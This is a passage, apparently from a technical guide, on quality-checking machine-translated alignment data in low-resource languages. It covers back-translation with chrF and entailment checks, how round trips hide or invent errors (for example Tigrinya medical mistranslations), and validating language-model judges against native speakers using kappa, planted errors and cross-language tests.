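Suppose a language identifier flags 5% of the good Assamese answers, 90% of the Bengali ones and 30% of the mixed ones. Removing the flagged answers reduces the ratio of Bengali to good answers to about a tenth of its original value, but the ratio of mixed to good answers only to about three-quarters. The developer can rely on the screen to remove most Bengali answers but needs another way to find the mixed ones.

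A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a screen catches 40 of 50 bad examples, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That is still precise enough to identify a screen as poor as LaBSE on Kokborok, which would have flagged most of the good examples on the first run. The developer should repeat the test whenever the generator changes, because a new model may make different mistakes.

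## Checking meaning by back-translation

Fast screens often miss a changed number or a dropped "not", because the sentence is still fluent, in the right language and close to its original by most similarity scores. In back-translation, a second model translates the example back into the original language, such as English, and the developer compares the result with the original. This takes one more model call per example and is attractive to teams with no one who speaks the language being checked.

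"Back-translation" also refers to a way of making training data, in which developers machine-translate ordinary text to get new sentence pairs. This is separate from the check, although one of the most useful studies of the check used models trained on such pairs.

### The procedure

1. Choose the backward system, which is the model that translates the text back. It should come from a different developer than the generator and, if possible, have learned the language from different text.
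2. Test it on translations known to be good. Take about 200 professional translations into the target language, translate them back and record the scores. Any loss here is the backward system's fault or harmless rewording.
3. Translate the dataset back, or a random sample of it. The prompt should ask for a literal translation and forbid corrections. The backward system must never see the original.
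4. Compare each result with the original. The usual tools are chrF, embedding similarity, an entailment model, or questions answered from both texts.
5. Set a threshold for each language and each kind of text. If a false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable, the cutoff is the score that 5% of the professional translations fall below.
6. Read the failures, ideally with a native speaker, and sort them into bad translations, bad back-translations and harmless rewording. Read some of the passes too, because the failures can't show what the check missed.

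Developers often skip the second step, and without it a low score is hard to interpret.

### Scoring the match with chrF

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015. To compute it, remove the spaces and list every sequence of one to six characters in both texts. For each length, precision is the share of the back-translation's sequences that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the back-translation. Let P and R be the averages of precision and recall over the six lengths. Then

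chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The 5 and the 4 come from the standard setting, which gives recall twice the weight of precision.

Suppose the original is "take the tablet before meals" and the back-translation is "take the tablet after meals".

| Sequence length | Matches | In the back-translation | In the original | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 0.913 | 0.875 |
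| 2 | 16 | 22 | 23 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 0.667 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 21 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 19 | 0.444 | 0.421 |
| Average | | | | 0.646 | 0.617 |

The score is 62.2. The back-translation "have the pill before eating", which means the same as the original, would have scored 28.1. A cutoff of 50 would keep the dangerous instruction and throw out the correct one.

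One wrong word lowers the chrF score only slightly, and even less in a long answer. chrF is therefore good at finding translations that have lost most of their content, but it often misses the small changes that do the most harm in medical or safety data.

### Comparing meaning instead of spelling

Embedding similarity tolerates rewording better than chrF does but tends to miss small changes. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, is stricter. The developer runs it in both directions. If the back-translation doesn't follow from the original, something has changed or been added. If the original doesn't follow from the back-translation, something has changed or gone missing.

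In a question-based comparison, a model writes questions about the original, such as "When should the patient take the tablet?", and answers them separately from the original and the back-translation. Different answers, such as "before meals" and "after meals", reveal an error, while rewording "take the tablet" as "have the pill" doesn't change the answer. A mismatch also shows the reviewer exactly where the problem is. But the method checks only the details covered by the questions, so every number, name, negation and condition needs a question.

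These comparisons are all made in English, where models are strong, but they can still be wrong. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 European languages. Each error changed one thing, such as a number, a unit or a negation. A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, translated the texts back into English. Oksanen then read 117 of the back-translations without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and judged whether each matched the correct original or the altered text.

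Simple rules that searched the English for the planted word agreed with Oksanen's judgment in 85% of cases. Cloudflare's decision model Clef, which judged whether the two English texts meant the same, agreed in only 66%. Clef agreed in 44% of cases where the error weakened "must" to "should", because it treated most such pairs as equivalent. The difference between those words can matter a great deal in a set of refusals or safety instructions.

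The rules also often missed errors that removed a condition, such as "after cleaning". Oksanen could see that the condition was missing in all 19 back-translations that tested this, but the rules detected the omission in only 42%. A developer should therefore test the comparison step separately, with pairs of English sentences whose relation is known.

Checking numbers and units doesn't require back-translation. A program that compared them directly between the original and the translation found every such error Oksanen had planted. It also raised false alarms on 38% of harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator. For a language like Bengali, which has its own digits, the developer would have to convert the digits before comparing them.

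### How a bad translation comes back correct

The check catches a defect only if the defect is still visible in the English and the comparison then flags it. If v is the share of defects that stay visible and d is the share of visible ones that the comparison flags, the catch rate is

c = v × d

A better comparison raises d, but c can never exceed v.

Back-translation can hide a defect when both systems have the same confusion, because the second mistake reverses the first. Oksanen recounts a simple case that Harold Somers described in 2005, in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly but the back-translation was perfect.

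The backward system can also correct errors in the text as it translates. A translation model produces English that is likely given both the foreign text and the English it was trained on, so when the foreign text contains something odd, the likelier English may be the correct version. Oksanen instructed the model to keep every number, negation and condition and to correct nothing, but it still removed some errors.

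Training the model on similar manuals made this much worse. The table gives the percentage of planted errors still visible in the back-translation.

| Planted error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70 | 60 |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94 | 30 |
| Removed negation | 85 | 66 |
| All five kinds | 87 | 67 |

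In one case, Oksanen changed the Estonian text to say that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model translated this back as "must". Oksanen's own reading of the back-translations supports the table. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained model.

Over the same training, the average chrF of the back-translations rose from 50.9 to 70.7, and the share that copied the English original word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. Most of the chrF gain came from passages close to the training manuals. On new text, chrF rose only from 48.5 to 50.6. A developer who chose the backward system by chrF would have picked the one that hid more errors.

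Memorised sentences explain only part of this. The trained model hid 71–73% of the weakened obligations in passages close to the training text, but also 37–49% of those in new passages. Oksanen points out that in 40% of the training pairs with "must" in the English, a faithful translation of the other language would not contain "must". Finnish or German manuals may use a different construction. The model learned from these pairs to use "must" in English instructions regardless of the foreign wording.

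Developers of alignment data may run into the same problem without training anything. They often translate well-known English instruction sets and mathematics problems, which a large model may have seen many times. When asked to back-translate a poor translation, the model could return the English it has memorised. This may be another reason for the very high scores of some reasoning problems in Updesh.

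Oksanen also trained the same small model to compare the English with the translation and report any difference, without back-translating. This direct checker found 90% of errors across the five kinds and flagged 3.4% of unaltered text. The untrained back-translator, with the rules, revealed 87% of the errors but flagged 24% of unaltered text. If all the flags on unaltered text were false alarms, filtering would multiply the odds of a defect in the remaining text by about 0.10 with the direct checker, 0.17 with the untrained back-translator and 0.40 with the trained one.

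The direct checker did much worse on real text. Oksanen ran it on 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and only one of the 20 it flagged contained a real difference. Of 20 random unflagged passages, two differed from the English, one because of an added word and the other because the wrong passages had been paired. If that proportion held for all 480 unflagged passages, the checker missed about 48 differences and found one. Twenty passages are far too few for a firm estimate, but a checker's catch rate on planted errors may not hold for natural ones.

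### How a good translation comes back wrong

A weak back-translation system can make a sound text look defective. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) lists English translations that Google's Gemini produced from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. A sentence that should have read "Several measures are commonly used to quantify mortality" came out as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll". A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?"

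A developer who used Gemini to check these Fulfulde sentences would conclude that the dataset contained misinformation, when the error was actually in Gemini's back-translation. The developer could not tell this from the English, because it is fluent. In a 2018 pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat, users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

Back-translation is particularly risky for short texts. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) found in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* that Google's models often failed to translate single words and very short inputs adequately, though adding a full stop at the end helped. Those models are now old, but a dataset full of one-word answers should still have its own back-translation threshold.

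The control in the second step of the procedure can show whether a low score comes from the answers or from the backward system. Suppose back-translated Odia answers average 58 on chrF. If professional Odia translations of similar material also average 58 when back-translated, the score is no evidence against the dataset. If they average 75, the answers probably have a problem. Scores from different languages can't be compared without such a control, because the backward system may translate one language much better than the other.

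### Using one model in both directions

Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, measured how much the choice of backward system affects the score. They trained three models to translate between Italian and Ladin, a language of about 30,000 speakers in the Italian Dolomites. All three models started from the same base model and differed mainly in whether their artificial sentence pairs came from a neural translator, a rule-based translator or OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

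Frontull and Moser then translated 10,000 Italian sentences into Ladin with each model and back with each model. The scores are chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences.

| Model that wrote the Ladin | Back with the neural-data model | Back with the rule-data model | Back with the GPT-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-data model | 81.3 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| Rule-data model | 83.0 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
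| GPT-data model | 76.5 | 71.5 | 82.0 |

Each model's Ladin scored highest when the same model translated it back, beating the average of the other two by 2 to 8 points. Yet on three separate test sets with human translations, the models' Ladin differed by no more than 1.5 points. Most of the spread in the table therefore has little to do with how good the Ladin was.

In round trips from Ladin through Italian, each backward model gave its highest score to its own Italian translations. A developer who used one of these models to choose the best translator would have chosen that same model.

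The likely reason is that each model learned both directions from the same artificial pairs. A model that has learned an odd Ladin word for an Italian one has also learned to translate that word back into Italian. A different model has to work from the Ladin text itself.

The scores are all rather high because the models had seen these sentences in training. The three models also share a base model, which makes them more alike than unrelated systems, so the advantage a model has when checking its own output might be larger if it were compared with an unrelated one. The practical rule is to back-translate with a system unrelated to any of the generators and, if possible, to use two such systems.

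### Two medical errors in Tigrinya

Tigrinya has about nine million native speakers, mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Digital Trends reported that machine translation had confused smallpox with syphilis in Tigrinya and translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Its report draws on Chandran (2026), *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article for the news site Rest of World.

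Digital Trends doesn't name the study or give the direction of translation. The source is most likely *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which used a publicly available system to classify healthcare translation errors in Amharic and Tigrinya. It found that errors were most common around medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language and differences in word order.

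These confusions are easy to understand. Smallpox and syphilis are both infectious diseases and appear in similar sentences, and translation models with little data often mix up words that occur in similar contexts. Bapna and colleagues, for example, found "tiger" translated as "miniature crocodile". In an English–Tigrinya health glossary on OppiaMobile, a mobile learning platform, the terms for antibiotics (ፀረ ተሃዋስያን) and insecticides (ፀረ ባልዕ) both begin with ፀረ, "anti-". *TIGQA* (2024), a Tigrinya question-answering dataset, records many cases where a system translated a term from only part of the original word, which could lead to confusing the two terms.

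Whether a round trip would reveal either error depends on which step made it.

| Tigrinya text | What the backward system does | English that comes back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Syphilis", should be "smallpox" | Distinguishes the two | Syphilis | Caught |
| "Syphilis", should be "smallpox" | Has the same confusion | Smallpox | Missed |
| "Intravenous insecticides", should be "antibiotics" | Translates literally | Intravenous insecticides | Caught |
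| "Intravenous insecticides", should be "antibiotics" | Guesses from context | Intravenous antibiotics | Missed |
| "Smallpox", correct | Confuses the two | Syphilis | False alarm |

A strong backward system may be more likely to hide the insecticide error than the smallpox error, even though the insecticide error is more absurd. "Antibiotics" is by far the likelier word after "intravenous", so the system may restore it. If "the patient has syphilis" is mistranslated as "the patient has smallpox", nothing in the context would lead the system to restore "syphilis". A faithful system would return "smallpox", and comparison with the original would catch the error.

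Back-translation should reveal other common Tigrinya errors more reliably. In 2023, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* examined Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Lesan on excerpts from 806 articles and found mistranslation and omission to be the most frequent problems. An omission usually stays visible because the backward system can't restore the missing content unless it can guess it or has memorised the original.

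Changing the input may not fix such errors. Nigatu and colleagues found that neither rewording the English first nor translating through a related language reduced the clinical risk when the underlying translation model was poor. For medical examples in a language the model translates poorly, the only sound options may be to remove the examples or pay a translator.

### Averages, single examples and human readers

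Research on round trips goes back two decades, and most of it concerns older systems. Somers found almost no correlation between the BLEU scores of translations and those of their round trips. BLEU counts matching word sequences. Oksanen reports a more favourable result from Jihyung Moon and colleagues in 2020. When they used measures of meaning, round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems, but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Frontull and Moser also cite Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues (2023) in support of using round trips to evaluate systems.

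Back-translation is more useful for comparing generators than for filtering individual examples. Much of the random error in the backward step averages out over thousands of sentences, so a developer can use the average score to tell whether one version of a generator is better than the previous one, provided that the backward system is unrelated to both. Filtering requires a separate judgment about each example, and the correlation was weak for single texts.

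Even the average score can be inflated if the generator leaves the English untranslated, because the round trip is then perfect. For languages without human reference translations, Bapna and colleagues used a round-trip measure that combined chrF with language identification. Checks on alignment data should do the same.

Other studies tested people who read back-translations, as a developer with no speakers of the language to consult would. In an experiment by Vilém Zouhar and colleagues (2021) with 52 users, seeing a back-translation made users more confident in their translations but didn't improve the translations. In a study by Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat (2025), English speakers who knew no Spanish made better decisions about whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share when they saw a back-translation. Oksanen reports that readers relied too heavily on the translation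 in 7.2% of cases with a back-translation and in 13.3% with explanations written by a language model.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which physicians judged English-to-Chinese machine translations of hospital discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians first rated each translation's accuracy and potential harm, from clinically insignificant to life-threatening. Quality estimation generally helped participants decide when to rely on a translation, but it failed on the most severe errors, as *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) notes. Back-translation more often exposed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction.

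These results are encouraging for careful human readers and somewhat less so for automatic filters. They also come from Spanish and Chinese, which translation systems handle well. In Tigrinya or Fulfulde, the same readers would see more false alarms and more repaired errors, and would be unable to tell them apart.

### Grammar, tone and register

A back-translator can turn an ungrammatical answer, even one full of wrong verb endings, into flawless English because it has learned to write correct English from all kinds of input. It removes stiff or foreign-sounding phrasing in the same way.

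Back-translation can also hide errors of register, such as the wrong pronoun for a grandmother. The tone of the English is unreliable too, because translating back can change it. In its examples from Lingala and Oromo, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* found simplified medical terms and mismatches in tone even where the translations were almost usable.

Translating into a related language may preserve more of the meaning than translating into English. Bapna and colleagues found that their models often translated better directly between similar languages than through English. A team checking Odia text could translate it into Hindi, which also distinguishes familiar from polite forms of "you", and ask a Hindi speaker to read it. The reader still couldn't tell from the translation whether the Odia was grammatical.

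### When there is no original

When a model writes text directly in the target language, there is no original to compare the back-translation with. The developer can instead use a short English brief, which the generator receives or writes before it writes the answer in the target language. The brief lists the facts, numbers and warnings the answer must contain, and whether it should help or refuse. After back-translating the answer into English, the developer checks it against each item in the brief, using an entailment model or a set of questions. chrF is useless here because the brief and the answer share few sentences.

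When an answer is based on a document, as in the native part of Updesh, the document can serve as the standard. The comparison should then test whether the document supports each claim in the answer, not whether the two match, because a good summary leaves things out.

If a task has neither a brief nor a document, the developer can translate the prompt and the answer into English with two unrelated systems and compare the results. A native speaker should check any passage where the translations disagree, because either at least one system mistranslated it or the text itself is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both systems may have corrected the same error in the text.

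Another option is to translate the generated text into English and then back into the target language. This is closer to a test of typical wording than of meaning. If the generator invented a verb ending, an unrelated translation system may return the standard one, and the mismatch will expose the error. If both systems learned the invented form, it comes back unchanged, though a morphological analyser or a word list may still catch it.

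## Testing a language-model judge before relying on it

Back-translation can show whether an answer kept its meaning, but not whether it is grammatical, polite or useful. Developers usually leave those questions to a language-model judge, which evaluates each example in the example's own language. A judge that is weak in Odia will still give a verdict on every Odia example, often with a plausible explanation. Developers have to measure how many defects the judge catches in that language, and how many sound examples it rejects, before using its verdicts.

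### Scoring and pairwise judging

In scoring, the judge receives one example and a rubric that describes what each score means. It returns a number, usually from 1 to 5, or a yes or no. The developer sets a cutoff and drops the examples that score below it.

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a prompt with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This produces preference pairs directly and can also rank generators by how often their answers win. It can't filter a dataset by itself, because the better of two bad answers still wins.

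Judges seem to agree with people more when comparing two responses than when scoring one. Watts and colleagues (2024) used kappa to measure GPT-4's agreement with native speakers in ten Indian languages. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 survey, the average was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for scores. Agreement on scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

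Judges are also better at ranking whole systems than at assessing single outputs. In a 2025 evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, the larger judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, ranked systems much as people did, but their scores for individual outputs correlated only moderately or weakly with human ones. When Lu and colleagues (2025) had open models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral judge translations, the models matched human ratings in 83–88% of comparisons between systems and in about 51–55% of comparisons between single translations. As with back-translation scores, errors average out over many texts, but this doesn't help a filter, which has to judge each example separately.

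### Comparing the judge with native speakers

The most direct test compares the judge's verdicts with labels from people who grew up speaking the language.

1. Draw a few hundred examples from the dataset itself. Take some at random and some from those the judge flagged, because a random sample may contain very few defects. Weight the two parts by their real shares when calculating overall rates.
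2. Have at least two native speakers label every example with the judge's rubric, without seeing its verdicts.
3. Run the judge with the same model version, prompt and settings that will be used on the full dataset.
4. Calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each language and each kind of defect.
5. Measure how well the speakers agree with one another. If they often disagree about what counts as stiff phrasing, no judge can match all of them.

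Many developers measure only the percentage of examples on which the judge and the native speakers agree, which is nearly useless when defects are rare. If a judge and a speaker each flag 10 of 500 examples, and only one example is flagged by both, they agree on 96.4% of the examples even though the judge missed nine of the ten that the speaker flagged.

| | Speaker flags | Speaker accepts | Total |
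|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge accepts | 9 | 481 | 490 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

They agree on 482 examples, or 96.4%. But two people who each flagged 2% of the examples at random would agree almost as often. Both would flag an example with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both would accept it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, which adds up to 96.08%. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

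κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.964 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.08

If the speaker is right, the judge caught one defect in ten. A judge that accepted everything would catch no defects, yet it would agree with the speaker 98% of the time, more often than this judge did. GPT-4o's agreement with native speakers on toxicity in Updesh had the same weakness.

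Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common defects are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound examples. Its kappa is 0.75 in a sample where half the examples are defective but 0.36 in one where 2% are, although the judge is no worse. Kappas from datasets with different defect rates therefore aren't comparable, and the developer should always report the catch rate and false-alarm rate as well.

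A test on a sample with few defects also gives only a rough estimate of the judge's catch rate. When a judge catches one defect out of ten, its true catch rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### What native speakers of Bashkir and Estonian found

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had six adapted models write texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. Three small open judges, pollux-judge-7b, M-Prometheus-7B and saiga_llama3_8b, scored the texts from 1 to 5. Three native speakers, who agreed with one another fairly well, scored 100 of them.

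The judges' scores correlated with the speakers' scores at 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for language correctness. The last correlation was not statistically significant, and with 100 texts, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.35. The judges may therefore have had some ability to recognize correct Bashkir, but far too little to filter texts.

The judges also used much less of the scale than the speakers did. Their average scores for the six models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82. The judges ranked the models in the wrong order on language correctness as well.

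| Model that wrote the Bashkir | Judges' average | Speakers' average |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |

A developer choosing a generator by the judges' scores for language correctness would have preferred GPT-2, an old and very small model, to the model whose Bashkir the speakers liked best. A cutoff is also hard to set when scores fall in a narrow range. If sound and defective examples all score between 2 and 3, a cutoff of 3 removes nearly everything, and a cutoff of 2.5 removes examples based on small random differences.

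Other studies found inflated scores. Hada and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters in nine languages and found that it tended to give higher scores where the raters disagreed. The survey describes this bias as strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. But the nine were English, Chinese, Japanese, Czech and five other European languages, all in classes 4 and 5 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. The result gives reason to expect inflated scores in Odia or Tigrinya, but the study didn't test either language. Another 2024 study by Hada and colleagues, which included Bengali and Swahili, found that GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to the human raters but did worse in languages such as Bengali.

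Native speakers can also notice problems that a rubric doesn't mention. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) asked three native Estonian speakers to rate 100 generated customer-support dialogues. The speakers found most of them coherent but complained of excessive formality, phrases that sounded translated from English, and customers whose names changed partway through. The speakers' agreement with each other was modest, with kappas of 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency. A judge with a kappa of 0.35 against one of these speakers would match that speaker about as well as the other two do. If clearer instructions led the speakers to agree more, the same score might look poor.

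Chung and Freienthal recommend testing a judge on about 100 expert-rated examples in the target language before relying on it. That can be enough to check whether the judge ranks generators sensibly. But a random sample of 100 is too small to measure what share of defects the judge catches, because at a defect rate of 5% it would contain about five defects.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors provides as many defects as the developer wants, with labels known in advance. The best design gives the judge two versions of each example, one sound and one with a single error, at different times and in random order. The developer then makes two counts:

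- how often the faulty version falls below the cutoff
- how often it scores lower than its own sound version

If the faulty version usually scores lower than the original but still passes, the judge detects the errors but the cutoff is too low, and raising it may solve the problem. If the faulty version rarely scores lower, no cutoff will help.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, used a graded version of this idea to test automatic metrics such as chrF and COMET. They had language models alter good texts at six levels, from harmless rewording (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5), and checked how closely each metric's scores followed the levels. The same scale can be used to test a judge. Level 0 is particularly useful because it shows whether the judge scores a sentence lower just for being worded differently.

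Eigler and colleagues also tested whether damaged texts could replace human ratings, by checking whether both ranked the metrics in the same order. The correlation between the two rankings reached 0.956 in Czech question answering, but it never exceeded 0.54 for translation from English into Hausa or 0.52 from Xhosa into Zulu. They suggest that the models used to damage the texts may be too weak in these languages. This is plausible, but the correlation also stayed below 0.5 for translation from English into Czech, a well-supported pair, so the models' weakness in a language can't be the whole explanation.

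In a low-resource language, a model asked to introduce one small mistake may introduce three or none. It may also replace a correct word with an invented one and treat the result as the harmless version. A native speaker should therefore write the errors, or at least approve each pair. Some of the errors should be real ones copied from the generator's output, as in the tests of the automatic screens.

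### Giving the judge the same content in several languages

One way to test a judge is to have it grade the same answer to a mathematics problem in several languages. This requires professional translations but no native speaker. Whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on the language, so a reliable judge should give the same verdict on every version. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong.

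Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the largest such comparison among these studies, with five judges, five tasks and 25 languages. The judges evaluated only the reference answers supplied with each dataset, so if those answers are all sound, every rejection is a mistake. The table gives these rejections for three of the tasks and the average kappa between languages across all five.

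| Judge | Reading answers rejected | Maths solutions rejected | Summaries rejected | Kappa, yes/no | Kappa, scores 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 15% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7% | 24% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 3% | 44% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2% | 25% | 44% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average only 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for scores. GPT-4o is the only judge close to 0.3 over both.

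Agreement with the English verdicts was better for European languages. Kappa was between 0.30 and 0.61 for answers to reading questions in Spanish and German, while one judge's kappa with its own English verdicts was 0.002 for mathematics in Telugu. Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, was no more consistent than Qwen, and larger versions of the same model weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

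Some of these kappas understate how consistent the judge was, because rejections, like defects, can be rare, and that can lower kappa even when agreement is high. GPT-3.5 rejected only 2% of the reading answers and had a kappa of 0.14 on them, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a much higher kappa on summaries, 0.54, but its verdicts agreed only about 79% of the time. The false-alarm rates are easier to interpret. A filter that rejects 44% of correct mathematics solutions would seriously damage a dataset.

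The study used only answers that were meant to be correct, so it could not measure how often a judge catches errors. A judge that accepted every answer would have raised no false alarms and given the same verdicts in every language. A developer who repeats the test should add translated answers with known errors to test whether a judge that flags a wrong dose in English also flags it in Telugu.

### Comparing generators across languages

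Chung and Freienthal used a looser version of the test. They had six models generate customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. If the models' relative abilities are similar across the three languages, a stable judge should rank the models in a similar order in each.

They report stable rankings for grammar, readability and fluency, but not for coherence. For coherence, Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't transfer between these languages.

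The same paper's average scores don't fit that conclusion. For any two languages, those averages put at least 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. The only ties or swaps are between the two best models and between the two worst. Many coherence averages are also close to the maximum of 3, where tiny differences decide the order. The paper may have calculated its rankings another way, but the coherence result is weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

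Another measure in the study does support the claim of instability. The judge had to infer from each dialogue what the generator had been told to write. Claude Sonnet 4's dialogues scored 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian, where they ranked first. But the generator may have followed its instructions better in Hungarian, so the judge may not account for all of the change.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, extended such tests to 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. Four open judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen2.5 in two sizes) scored mostly reference answers, using up to nine versions of the prompt. The researchers ranked the prompts for each judge by the scores they produced, then compared the rankings. For translations, the average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.46 in high-resource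 languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. A prompt that raises one judge's scores in Yoruba or Tigrinya may therefore lower another's, so a prompt recommended in another study has to be tested again with the judge that will use it.

### How researchers usually validate judges

The 2026 survey found that some papers report no such tests even where they matter most. It covered the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned language-model judges, 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Ten of the 33 used GPT models as their only judge. Eight reported no check against human or gold-standard labels, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages.

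One of the three papers used GPT-4o as the sole judge of Nepali and cited earlier work on such models' multilingual ability to justify the choice. Another treated GPT-4o's preferences in 18 languages, including Yoruba and Telugu, as correct labels. The third had three commercial models score answers in Yoruba and never compared the scores with a Yoruba speaker's.

In other cases, researchers checked the judge only in English. Mendonça and colleagues (2024) built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey's table lists 23 papers that compared the judge with human or gold labels. Only two of them did so just in English, and most of the others covered every language they used, although the survey concludes that validation is still mostly done in English. More often, the surveyed papers had no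 check at all or relied on one that someone else had done in English.

The survey ends with a checklist for researchers. The questions most relevant to a developer of alignment data are these:

- Would a simpler metric do the job as well as a judge?
- Did more than one judge evaluate the data?
- In which languages did someone validate the judge, and in which did nobody?
- How uncertain are the results in each language?
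- Did people evaluate at least some of the data in every language?
- How were those people chosen, and how well do they know the language and the subject?

A supplier who can't answer the third question for Odia has no evidence that its Odia scores mean anything.

### Adding judges or changing the model family

Fu and Liu proposed taking a majority vote among Llama-3.3, Qwen-2.5 and Aya-Expanse. They reported that the vote was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it beat the best of the three in only two of ten cases. Averaged over the five tasks, the vote's kappa was 0.29 for yes/no verdicts and 0.20 for scores, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for Qwen alone. Voting protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is bad, but one who has tested all three could use the best one at a third of the cost.

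Models tend to rate their own text too highly, and using a judge from a different model family than the generator can reduce this bias. The survey points out that in languages few models support, the generator and the judge may have to be chosen from the same few models.

A judge from a different model family can also be worse. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, the two Qwen judges' average scores under the various prompts had a correlation of 0.82, while Gemma's were almost unrelated to those of the other three judges. With the plainest prompt, Gemma gave reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29 out of 5, so part of its disagreement with the others was probably error rather than useful independence.

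### Reference answers and English instructions

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare with, so the judge depends less on its own knowledge. For translated alignment data, the English original can serve as the reference. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called Hercule for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. According to the survey, its kappa with GPT-4o's scores was 0.69–0.75 with a reference answer and 0.63–0.68 without one. References in English worked slightly better than references in the language of the answer. A reference helps modestly, but judges sometimes ignore it and rely on what they learned in training.

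Developers can also keep the judge's instructions in English and leave only the example in the target language. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compared this with translating everything into Spanish or Basque. When the test rubrics were in English, judges trained on English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. For Estonian, Chung and Freienthal found that translating the instructions changed gpt-5-mini's scores by less than 0.05.

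Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect of translating a judge's instructions depends on the judge. On the same content, translated instructions raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. The largest drop, in Yoruba, was over two points. English instructions are a sensible default, but a developer should try both.

One of the nine prompting methods in that study was to translate the example itself into English before judging it. Across all tasks, the choice of method explained 1.2% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge 8.7%, while particular combinations of the two explained another 5.6%. A translation step is therefore unlikely to make up for a bad judge. As in back-translation, the translator may also correct errors in the example before it reaches the judge. Translating first makes sense for checking facts or reasoning if a separate check covers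 the language.

### Judges trained for the task

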